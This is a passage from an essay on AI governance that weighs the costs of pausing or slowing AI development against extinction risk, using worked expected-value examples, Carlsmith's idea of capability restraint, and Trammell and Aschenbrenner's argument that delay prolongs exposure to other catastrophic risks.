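Katja Grace thinks regulating AI too heavily would be a far smaller error than regulating it too lightly, because society can repeal a rule but can't recover from extinction. Opponents answer that a halt may be just as hard to reverse. Even if investors and skilled teams came back, voters might never agree it was safe to start again, so stopping now could mean giving up the technology. Leicht calls it a blunder to stop and then resume from a worse position, though he is more sympathetic to pacing.

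In the worked example, a temporary delay loses 1 and a disaster loses 100, which reflects Grace's view. A permanent halt loses the whole 10. If the wait has a 20 percent chance of becoming permanent, waiting is worth 0.8 × 9(1 − q). It then beats launching now only when the probability of disaster, q, exceeds about 2.7 percent, compared with 1 percent when the delay is certain to be temporary. If the halt is certain to be permanent, the threshold is about 9 percent.

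These numbers therefore support Grace's position for anyone who puts the danger above 9 percent, even if the pause never ends, and her opponents' position for anyone who puts it below 1 percent, even if the pause ends on time. Between those figures, the answer depends on how likely the pause is to become permanent, so people who want a pause should be willing to say how it would end. The numbers also assume that disaster is ten times as bad as success is good. In Bostrom's calculation for people alive today, success counts for more than disaster, because it adds more than 1,300 years to the average life and disaster takes away 40.

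The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats restraint as an ability, which avoids some of this dispute. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), he lists three things that help a civilisation develop AI safely: progress in safety techniques, the ability to evaluate risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold back development when safety requires it. A government that can verify how companies use their computing power and order them to slow down does not have to use that ability.

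Building that ability costs far less than a year's delay and provides the option in the worked example. It also creates the kind of power that officials misuse in Conner's hypothetical cases, so it would need published rules and a right of appeal.

### Other dangers that AI might reduce

Slowing AI also means that people live with other threats for longer. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner developed this point in their work on growth and existential risk. As Gan summarises it, faster technological development can lower total risk when staying at the current level of technology is not safe.

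Their argument separates risk that accumulates with time from risk that comes with each advance. Suppose nuclear war or an engineered disease has a 0.1 percent chance each year of ending civilisation until better technology removes the danger. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is about 5 percent, and if faster growth shortens it to 25 years, the total is about 2.5 percent. Risk that comes with each advance, such as the risk of a dangerous experiment going wrong, stays the same in total if the world makes the same advances faster.

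In this example, a year's delay adds 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk from causes other than AI. If extinction is valued as a $3.4 quadrillion loss, the added risk costs $3.4 trillion, nearly as much as the services lost under Gan's stricter plan. If AGI is safe, no reduction in AI risk offsets this cost, so a slowing measure meant to lower the chance of extinction could raise it. If AGI is dangerous, the plan has to remove more than 0.1 points of AI risk to make people safer, and by Gan's figures it removes far more.

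The size of the effect depends on whether AI reduces those dangers. A model that helps doctors design a vaccine might also help a terrorist design the disease, and responding to an attack may take longer than launching one. If AGI is impossible, delay presumably also postpones less protection.

Gan also points out that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single quantity that grows faster or slower, whereas governments can influence which technologies come first. A limit on using AI to build more powerful AI would avoid part of the harm they describe if existing models could still be used to develop vaccines and software defences. Amodei's waiting period and Larsen and Dean's cap are both limits of this kind, but a rule that kept everyone from using finished models would not be.
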